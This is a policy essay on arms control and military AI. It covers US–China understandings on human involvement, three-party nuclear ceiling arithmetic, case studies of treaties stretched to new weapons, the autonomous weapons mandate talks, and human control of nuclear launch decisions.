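Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met without Putin. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the principle that Joe Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major" operations, and most military uses of AI would not be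 part of a major operation.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. So the United States was following much of Dodge and Hochberg's advice while reaching the kind of understanding they consider futile. Bessent saw no conflict between the two, and there may not be one. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating with it.

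More talks may follow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). The phrase seems to mean good relations in general here, so the plan may have little to do with nuclear weapons.

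### Why three nuclear powers are harder to balance than two

Even if all three countries wanted limits, they would struggle to agree on the numbers. Equal ceilings are an obvious bargain between two countries, because neither is behind if, for example, the United States and Russia may each deploy 1,500 warheads.

Now suppose China also gets 1,500 warheads. The three countries would be equal individually, but any two together would have 3,000 against the third's 1,500. If the United States worried about Russia and China combining, it might ask for 3,000. Russia would then face 4,500 American and Chinese warheads and could make the same argument.

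| Ceilings for the United States, Russia and China | United States against the other two | Russia against the other two | China against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500, 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 against 3,000 | 1,500 against 3,000 | 1,500 against 3,000 |
| 3,000, 1,500 and 1,500 | 3,000 against 3,000 | 1,500 against 4,500 | 1,500 against 4,500 |
| 3,000, 4,500 and 1,500 | 3,000 against 6,000 | 4,500 against 4,500 | 1,500 against 7,500 |

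If each of the three countries insists on matching the other two combined, the only warhead ceilings that satisfy them all are zero. With ceilings of *a*, *b* and *c*, *a* must be at least *b + c*, *b* at least *a + c*, and *c* at least *a + b*. Adding the three inequalities shows that the total must be at least twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

Matching matters less if a country only wants to survive an attack and be able to strike back. If 500 of America's 1,500 warheads were on submarines that nobody could find, those 500 would survive a Russian attack, or a joint Russian and Chinese one. If all three countries had forces like this, equal ceilings could work well enough.

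But military planners usually want more than that. American nuclear plans include an enemy's weapons among their targets, so a second large rival adds more targets. The United States would also want to deter China after a war with Russia. If it had fired 1,000 of its 1,500 warheads at Russia, it would face China's 1,500 with only 500. And if new sensors made submarines easier to find, even the force held back for retaliation might not be safe.

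A third country also makes violations harder to deal with. If Russia broke a two-party treaty, the United States could respond by adding warheads, and only Russia would have to worry about them. If China broke a three-party treaty and the United States responded the same way, the new warheads could also reach Russia. Russia might then want more warheads of its own, even though it had complied with the treaty.

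The parties would also have to agree on where to set the ceilings. Equal ceilings near New START's 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal. Much lower equal ceilings would require the United States and Russia to make large cuts first, as China has long demanded. Unequal ceilings would require China to accept a smaller force by treaty. Japan agreed to fewer battleships than the United States or Britain at the Washington Naval Conference, but gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

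This arithmetic is a good reason to share Perry World House's doubts about a three-way version of New START. It does not apply to hotlines, advance warning of missile tests, or a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. If China promises not to let an AI system fire its missiles, neither the United States nor Russia needs a larger arsenal in response.

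## What happened when treaties were stretched to new technologies

Governments have tried to fit new technologies into old agreements since at least the early 1970s, with mixed results. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added new nerve agents to its lists in about a year, but countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without starting to negotiate a treaty.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, offer a way to explain such differences. Their report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, surveys attempts to restrain weapons from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties. They count an agreement as successful only if it changed what states did, and they think success depends on two things:

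- **Desirability** is how much states want restraint. They weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to stability.
- **Feasibility** is whether restraint can last. It helps if the rule is clear, states are able to follow it, they can check on each other, and few of them have to agree.

Whether states give up a weapon usually depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but nuclear powers keep them because nothing else is as effective. The CNAS report also finds that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing on its success", which weakens the case for putting binding rules above all else.

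The criteria were designed to explain why states accept limits in the first place. When states try to extend an existing agreement, its wording and amendment rules also matter.

### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. Those defences then consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, but the negotiators knew that someone might later invent a different kind, such as a laser. They attached Agreed Statement D to the treaty to cover systems "based on other physical principles". If either country created one, the two governments would discuss specific limits on it and amend the treaty to include any they agreed on.

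In 1983 Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space. Two years later his administration announced a new reading of the treaty, which Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had worked out. It went roughly as follows:

1. Article II defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.
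2. Article V banned the development and testing of space-based systems, but only systems of the kind defined in Article II.
3. Lasers therefore came under Agreed Statement D alone, which restricted their deployment but not their testing.

This reading allowed the United States to test a laser in orbit, which the traditional reading prohibited. Supporters of the traditional reading thought the word "currently" showed that the list in Article II only described 1972 technology, and that the definition covered anything built to stop long-range missiles. In their view, Agreed Statement D dealt only with lasers at fixed sites on land, which Article V did not mention and which a country could therefore develop but not deploy.

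The traditional reading prevailed, mainly because of Congress. Within days of the announcement, the secretary of state, George Shultz, said that the programme would follow the traditional reading even though the new one was legally justified. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the new reading in 1987, and Congress then refused to fund tests that would have violated the traditional one. Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

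Agreed Statement D helped keep lasers out of orbit, although restraint required little sacrifice because no laser was close to being able to destroy a missile from space. The treaty was also feasible because only two countries had to agree, and each could watch the other's test sites by satellite.

The treaty ended because the United States changed what it wanted. By 2001 George W. Bush valued a defence against a few North Korean missiles more than he valued the treaty, and the United States withdrew the next year. The negotiators had prepared for exotic technology, but the defence the United States left the treaty to build uses radar-guided interceptor missiles. They are much better than the ones of 1972 but don't rely on any new physical principle.

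### New START and Russia's new weapons

Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons in March 2018 and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. New START covered one of them, the Avangard glider, without amendment because the missile that carried it already counted under the treaty. Russia showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019 and put the first ones into service the following month.

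*Nuclear Arms Control in an Evolving World*, a paper from about 2020, criticized existing treaties for not explicitly addressing hypersonic weapons. They did not, but Avangard shows that a treaty can sometimes limit a technology without mentioning it.

Two of the other weapons were harder to bring under New START. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range. Neither fitted the categories that the treaty counted, because neither is a ballistic missile or a heavy bomber. The only remaining option was Article V, which did not oblige Russia to accept any limits on them.

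American officials raised the weapons with Russia, whose officials replied that the treaty did not cover them and that including them would require an amendment. Nelson wrote in 2022 that such "exotic" systems appeared to fall under New START but that nobody had yet brought them under control. The claim that they fell under the treaty seems too strong. The two governments never settled the question, and Russia was still testing both weapons in October 2025, less than four months before the treaty expired.

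The treaty therefore covered Avangard but not the other two weapons, even though the two countries, the inspectors and the commission were the same. Feasibility explains only part of this, because inspectors could have counted torpedoes in port or cruise missiles at a base with new procedures. The main reasons were that Avangard needed no new agreement and that Russia had little incentive to limit the other two without getting something in return, since it saw them as insurance against American missile defences.

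### The chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most adaptable text of any of these agreements because it defines a weapon by its purpose. Even for a permitted use, people may hold a toxic chemical only in types and quantities that make sense for that use. Separate lists, called schedules, set out which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors check, but a poison not on them is still illegal as a weapon.

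In 1899, countries meeting at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas. As the CNAS report notes, they did not ban gas released from canisters, and Germany used this loophole early in the First World War.

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Soviet scientists had developed the Novichoks during the Cold War, but the modern convention's lists had never included them. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, then made its own proposal. In November 2019 the parties approved the first proposal and a revised version of the Russian one, both by consensus. The changes, the first ever made to the lists, took effect in June 2020 without any parliament having to ratify them.

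This is probably the clearest success in extending an agreement to new weapons, but it did not stop people from using them. After Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, was poisoned in August 2020, the convention's inspectorate found a nerve agent in his blood that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. The convention's purpose-based definition still covered it, but the convention included no punishment that could deter a government willing to deny everything.

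The convention also lets its members vote when they cannot agree. In 2021 they decided by 85 votes to 10, over Russia's opposition, that police may not spray drugs that act on the central nervous system. Russian forces had done this during the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, and the gas killed more than 100 hostages.

By the CNAS criteria, chemical weapons are a favourable case for arms control. They have some military value, since even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, but most governments think the suffering and the risk of retaliation outweigh it. "No gas" is also an unusually clear rule. It would be much harder to write a purpose-based definition for AI that everyone understood the same way.

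### Hacking software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members can add an item to their control list whenever they all agree. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

The rule controlled the systems for creating and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but did not directly control the software itself. The control on technical knowledge was the problem, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often has to explain how to exploit it so that the maker can fix it. If the researcher is in Texas and the maker's engineers are in Germany, that explanation could count as an export that needs a licence.

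When the US Commerce Department published a draft of its version in May 2015, companies and researchers objected strongly. According to Nelson, they worried that the controls would stop companies from sharing information about threats and would harm "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders (often abroad) to find flaws. The department withdrew the draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt people who disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

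Nelson treats the episode as typical of the trouble that commercial dual-use technology causes for arms control. That is fair, but the episode also shows that members can repair a bad rule. They had all wanted to control spyware, and none of them had much reason to defend the wording that drew objections.

It is less clear whether the repaired rule restrains anyone. Each government still decides which exports to allow. Italy, for example, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it only in 2016. Many governments also buy this software for their own police and spies, so they want restraint less than they suggest in public. By the CNAS definition of success, the members fixed the text but have not shown that they changed much behaviour.

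### Did new technology undo the INF Treaty?

Nelson also argues that the INF Treaty unravelled because of "disputes over newer technologies, including missiles and unmanned aerial vehicles". If this is right, better definitions might have saved the treaty, and anyone extending treaties to AI should worry about how quickly definitions go out of date.

The main missile in dispute was Russia's 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The 1987 treaty banned exactly this type of missile if its range was between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the United States had destroyed its own to comply. In 2014 American officials publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and they later named the 9M729. Russia admitted that the missile existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres.

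This was a dispute about a fact, so changing the definitions would not have settled it. According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia had hidden the violation by using an exemption in the treaty. The exemption let a country test a cruise missile to long range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. He said Russia tested the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher, then over short distances from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

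Nelson's claim fits Russia's complaints about the United States better. Russia said that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile because they were unmanned and used wings to stay in the air. The United States replied that drones come back and land. The negotiators in 1987 had not considered armed drones, so the technology had outgrown the definition. Russia also objected to American missile defence launchers in Romania because the US Navy used similar launchers to fire cruise missiles from ships. That complaint, though, was about an existing type of launcher in a new place, not a new technology.

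The INF Treaty ended in 2019 mainly because Russia appeared to be cheating and the United States decided that it no longer wanted to be bound alone. The United States complained about Russia's 9M729 missile, and Donald Trump also objected that the treaty did not limit China, which had built many missiles of the banned ranges. New technology gave Russia an extra argument, but it does not explain the American withdrawal very well.

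### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons lets countries add a protocol for each new weapon, which should make it easy to extend, but they have not added one since 2003. Its members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and held informal meetings in each of the next three years. In 2016 they set up a formal group of governmental experts.

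Progress since then has largely been changes to the group's instructions. In December 2021 members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025).

The United States opposed a treaty throughout. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating". The United States worried that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that obeyed it, and would not address the dangers of faulty algorithms outside autonomous weapons. The second point is a good one, as the strike on the school in Minab suggests, but the answer is to add rules for those algorithms as well as for autonomous weapons.

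The convention was also functioning poorly as an institution. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports that members skipped the general debate at their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes. The UN General Assembly nevertheless called on members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

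#### What the experts agreed in September

The group finished its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records what the group's members saw as its achievements. They had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons after years of failing to do so. They had also agreed that international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) applies to these weapons, and that complying with it requires human control and judgement.

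Supporters of a treaty were unhappy about what the final text left out. Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Brazil said that the text had weakened the prohibitions and dropped the requirements, found in every earlier draft, that the weapons be reliable and predictable and their use traceable. Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Nearly all of these countries still thought the text was a good enough basis for negotiations.

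Russia's delegate said, through an interpreter, that "we do not see any convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. Russia repeated that existing law was enough and added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It accepted that humans should control them but wanted each state to decide how. A treaty on those terms would restrict very little, since a state could call almost any arrangement "control".

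The American delegate was more positive about the report but more cautious about what should follow. The delegate said the group "simply needs more time to make more progress" on some issues, including how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The United States suggested a mandate lasting several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), it had also declined, at an earlier session in March, to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

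Some of the states in the middle had genuine reservations. Singapore said it shared the hope for binding rules, but that a premature treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. India also wanted more time and warned against stigmatising the technology. China supported further rules in principle, but only under a mandate that every member could accept.

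#### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most of the 128 parties supported negotiations on a binding agreement, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Estimates of the majority depend on what is counted. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), Stop Killer Robots said that 130 countries worldwide favoured a binding instrument and only about a dozen opposed one. During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states, which Jurist describes as supporting or open to negotiating such an instrument.

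There were at least four proposals for what the next mandate should be:

- About a dozen states wanted to finish a binding protocol within a year.
- The Peruvian chair of the relevant committee proposed two years for a binding protocol.
- Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left the legal status open.
- The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

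Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. At the preparatory meeting, it had objected to observers who made "politicized" accusations against member states, according to the United Nations' transcript of the opening session (2026). A Western diplomat had expected Russia to stop the European Union, which attends as an observer, from speaking in November.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the rest of the week. The two-year proposal had the support of a clear majority, but the decision required consensus, and the text got weaker each time its supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States:

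1. By Thursday evening, square brackets surrounded all the main parts, which meant that members had not agreed on them. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
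3. That night it became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer mentioned binding force.
5. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced the first, and the second had gone.

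Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Other delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Whether or not it was, saying it could not agree gave Russia leverage, because the other delegations wanted to leave with an agreement.

Under the final mandate, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The members will have to agree on that too, so Russia and the United States can still veto a treaty after two more years of work.

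Diplomats can write treaty language whether they are told to "negotiate" or to "elaborate". But "negotiate" would have committed governments to seek a deal, and would have made it harder for Russia to claim later that it had only agreed to a discussion. The experts had already been told to "elaborate" in 2021. The gain over five years was that they were now to elaborate "an instrument" rather than "possible measures".

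Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold calls the process non-committal and thinks states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Løvold seems closer to the truth about binding rules, but the Swiss have a point that the experts now have to produce a text. Even a non-binding text could be useful if it clearly set out what human control requires.

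The CNAS criteria predict roughly this outcome. Armed forces have already used semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and states are reluctant to give up weapons they are using. The weapons' software is also hard to inspect. The consensus rule makes agreement harder still because every member must consent, including those that value the weapons most.

### AI at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

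Negotiators at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference already had a forum for discussing the subject, but they deleted every mention of AI. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

Removing AI from the final document did not save it, so other disagreements probably prevented its adoption. The parties work by consensus, so a dispute over any nuclear issue can block the whole document, including anything it says about AI. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed when Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

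Even a successful conference would not have legally extended the treaty to AI, because its final documents are political commitments. The parties could have promised, for instance, to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but they would not have added an obligation that inspectors could check. This makes the deletion more significant, because the negotiators could not keep even a reference that would have required very little of the nuclear powers.

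### What separates the successes from the failures

| Agreement | What the text allowed | What governments tried | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, lasers | Talks on limits for systems using "other physical principles" | The United States tried to reinterpret the treaty to permit tests in space | 8 years, 1985–1993 | The stricter reading survived; the United States withdrew in 2002 to build ordinary interceptors |
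| New START, Avangard | Counting any intercontinental ballistic missile and its warheads | Russia declared and displayed the system | 21 months from unveiling to deployment | Covered without an amendment |
| New START, Poseidon and Burevestnik | Raising new kinds of weapons in the commission | The United States raised them; Russia said they were outside the treaty | Almost 8 years | Unresolved when the treaty expired |
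| Chemical Weapons Convention, Novichoks | A ban based on purpose, with lists that members can change without ratification | Two proposals to add nerve agents | 13 months to agree, 20 to take effect | Lists updated; a poisoning with an unlisted agent followed |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, intrusion software | Adding items by consensus | A broad rule, then a rewrite | 4 years to rewrite; over 8 for the American rule | Better wording; little evidence of restraint |
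| INF Treaty, 9M729 missile | A ban that already covered the missile type | The United States tried to make Russia comply | 5 years, 2014–2019 | The treaty ended |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, autonomous weapons | New protocols by consensus | A majority sought a binding protocol | 13 years so far | A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, AI | Political commitments by consensus | References to AI in the 2026 final document | One conference | References deleted, and no final document |

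The clearest successes involved something the treaty already covered. Avangard was carried by a missile that New START counted, and Novichoks were illegal as weapons before anyone listed them, so nobody had to persuade Russia to accept a new principle. With Poseidon and autonomous weapons, the states that wanted limits first had to persuade a government that preferred none that limits should exist.

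Flexible procedures help, but they can't replace agreement on what members want. The Wassenaar Arrangement uses consensus, like the autonomous weapons talks, but its members still fixed their mistake because they broadly wanted the same thing. Voting helped members of the Chemical Weapons Convention overrule Russia on drugs used by police. If the countries in the autonomous weapons talks had been able to vote in Geneva in November, they would probably have got a mandate for a treaty, and the United States and Russia would probably have declined to join it.

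This record is mildly encouraging for extending treaties to new missiles and much less so for AI. Negotiators can define a missile by its range and launcher, or a poison by its purpose, so that a treaty can also cover later inventions. The experts' agreed description of autonomous weapons might eventually serve as a similar definition, but there is no existing ban to apply it to, and the countries with the most to give up are not yet willing to create one.

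## Whether non-binding commitments change what states do

Shaping how technologies develop relies mostly on political commitments, and a government that keeps one may only have promised what it was going to do anyway. A fair test therefore has to cover what the government gave up, what its armed forces did afterwards, and what they would probably have done without the promise.

### The pledge on anti-satellite missiles

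In November 2021 Russia fired a missile from the ground at Cosmos 1408, one of its own dead satellites. The impact left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. In April 2022 Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, promised that the United States would not carry out "destructive, direct-ascent" tests, in which a missile flies straight to a satellite and destroys it without first going into orbit.

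Jenkins wrote that shaping was "already paying dividends" in space, and pointed to the UN General Assembly, which voted 155 to 9 that December to back the American idea. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the promise, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and all European Union members.

Most of the states that pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests had nothing to give up. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a direct-ascent missile, and of these only the United States made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution calling for such pledges, and India abstained. Russian and Chinese diplomats objected that the United States could keep weapons it had already tested, and said they preferred a treaty against weapons in space.

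No country destroyed a satellite this way in the three years after Harris's announcement, but this is weak evidence that the commitment changed what states did, because such tests were already rare. China carried one out in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021, or four in about 15 years. If tests happened at random at that rate, there would be a 45% chance of seeing none in any three-year period and a 30% chance in four and a half years.

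An older episode is better evidence that political commitments can work. In 1983 the Soviet Union promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. An American fighter jet destroyed a satellite with a missile in September 1985, and Congress then barred the Air Force from testing the missile against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union held back. The Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988, and nobody carried out another test of this kind until 2007. Soviet restraint gave Congress a reason to stop an active programme. The 2022 pledge required much less of the United States, which had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and which could still practise against an empty point in space.

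The pledge also leaves most space weapons unrestricted. A government can comply while building anti-satellite missiles, firing them past satellites, jamming signals or putting interceptors in orbit. Golden Dome, the missile shield that Donald Trump announced in January 2025, would include such interceptors. In 2026 the Pentagon openly acknowledged its space weapons, as *Arms Control Today* reported in October, without breaking the pledge.

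Binding law also has gaps in this area. Since 2024, American officials have accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon that could destroy satellites from orbit. The Outer Space Treaty prohibits Russia from placing such a weapon in orbit but not from developing one.

Still, the pledge is clear about what it prohibits. Several countries track debris with radar, so they would detect a destructive test within hours, without inspectors. This makes the pledge easier to check than many treaties, whereas there is no comparable way to check promises about AI.

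### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

In February 2023 the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to train the people who use military AI, review whether new systems are lawful, test them throughout their service life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

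More than 40 countries had joined the United States by that November, including some in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, according to CNAS (2024). A year later the total was close to 60, but Russia and China had not joined.

For the United States, the declaration mostly put existing rules into an international text. The Pentagon had had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and updated the weapons policy in January 2023, a month before the declaration's launch. American conduct that matches the declaration would almost certainly have happened without it.

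The declaration could matter more to smaller armies that had no rules of their own and could now copy some. Endorsing governments met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups to help each other put it into practice. This was useful, but it is hard to find a weapon that any government cancelled, delayed or redesigned as a result.

The text also became narrower. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Daryl Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that the original draft called on governments to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the version now in force doesn't mention this. He adds that American diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under Trump, whose administration wants the armed forces to adopt AI and autonomous weapons faster.

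The administration has not rescinded the declaration, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technology* describes two new directives in which the administration sought to speed up the use of advanced AI in national security but also added new restraints. These are national rules, so a later president could drop them without breaking a promise to another country.

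The summits have gone backwards, at least as far as the largest military powers are concerned. The Netherlands and South Korea started them as a series on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM:

- At The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action.
- In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". The United States was among them, but China was not.
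- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China both declined.

The A Coruña document made only modest demands. It affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and called for testing, training and clear chains of command. It also called for governments to share information about how they supervise military AI, but only where this suited their national security. The refusals could be a sign that governments expect even mild promises to constrain them, since they have little reason to reject a promise they consider empty. The Trump administration's refusal may be weak evidence of this, because it dislikes many multilateral documents.

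Kimball thinks the summits have done important work but cover too many topics, from autonomous weapons to innovation, to deal properly with nuclear weapons. He thought the informal exchanges on military AI that the General Assembly proposed in 2025 were also inconclusive.

### Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon

All five recognised nuclear powers have now promised, in some form, that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No other promise has as much support among nuclear powers. Kimball collects their statements, whose wording differs more than one might expect.

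| Who and when | What humans are to control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human judgement is to "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| United States, 2026 | A human stays "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" |

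The American, British and French wording includes "informing" a decision, so it covers an AI program that sorts radar data before an officer sees it. The principle that Biden and Xi endorsed might not cover such a program, because a person would still make the final choice. The Seoul blueprint also used the broader wording. China declined to endorse the blueprint in September 2024 and accepted the narrower principle two months later, although it may have had other reasons to refuse the blueprint.

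For the United States, the 2024 statement changed nothing in practice. The Pentagon had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would always keep a human in the loop. Congress then wrote a similar principle into legislation in 2024, which gives it a stronger basis than a leaders' statement does.

For China it was a bigger step, since American officials had spent months asking China and Russia to match the Western promise. But CNAS (2026) reported in May that the US and China had held no follow-on discussions, and urged Trump to hand the subject to experts who could work out what human control means in concrete terms. Later that month the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the two countries had agreed to keep discussing whether to set joint guardrails on AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Hegseth*, quotes him as also wanting to "maintain an advantage", and he admitted there was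 a tension between the two aims.

In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November they reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

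#### Why nuclear powers voted against a principle they accept

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. It urged nuclear powers to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to make sure AI systems cannot independently start a decision to use nuclear weapons. More than 110 countries voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, although all four say they keep humans in control.

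They presumably objected to the word "operationalizing" and to the request to publish. A government can affirm the principle in a sentence, but to show how it applies the principle, it has to describe part of its command system. Nuclear powers also tend to prefer discussing such matters among themselves rather than in a body where countries without nuclear weapons have most of the votes.

The same split appeared in December 2026 at the first conference to review the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that the 75 countries involved called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, so the call came only from countries with no nuclear launch systems of their own.

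### Why banning machine launch is the easy part

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch. Soviet history offers some support. In the 1980s the Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. That was about as strong a reason as a country could have to build an automatic launch system, yet the Soviet Union considered one and decided against it. The system it built instead, Perimeter, could pass on a launch order after the leadership had died, but only if a few officers in a deep bunker took the final step. The Soviet Union kept those officers in the system without any international commitment to do so.

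A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would mostly forbid something that no state wants to do. An article in War on the Rocks argues that avoiding AI control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. A ban would still be worth having in case a future government became frightened enough to change its mind, but it would be weak evidence that promises change what states do.

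The harder problem is what AI does before a human decides. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made this the main point of a speech in September 2026. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) argues that the most serious risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons.

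Shanahan separates the authority to direct nuclear forces from the hardware and software that carry information and orders. The pledges deal mainly with authority, but AI is entering nuclear command and control through the hardware and software, and through conventional military systems that also supply information to nuclear commanders. The head of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was already "integral" to the command's data analysis.

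#### How a human can approve a machine's mistake

Suppose a warning system checks for a nuclear attack every day. It detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of an attack on any given day in peacetime is one in a million, then over a million days the system would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. An officer who believed every alarm because the system is right on 99.99% of days would nearly always be wrong to do so.

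Now suppose the country's leaders think war is close and put the chance of an attack today at one in a hundred. The same alarm would then look 99% likely to be real. If their estimate is too high because an AI summary of the intelligence exaggerated the danger, they could launch in response to a false alarm, even though a human made the decision, as the pledges require.

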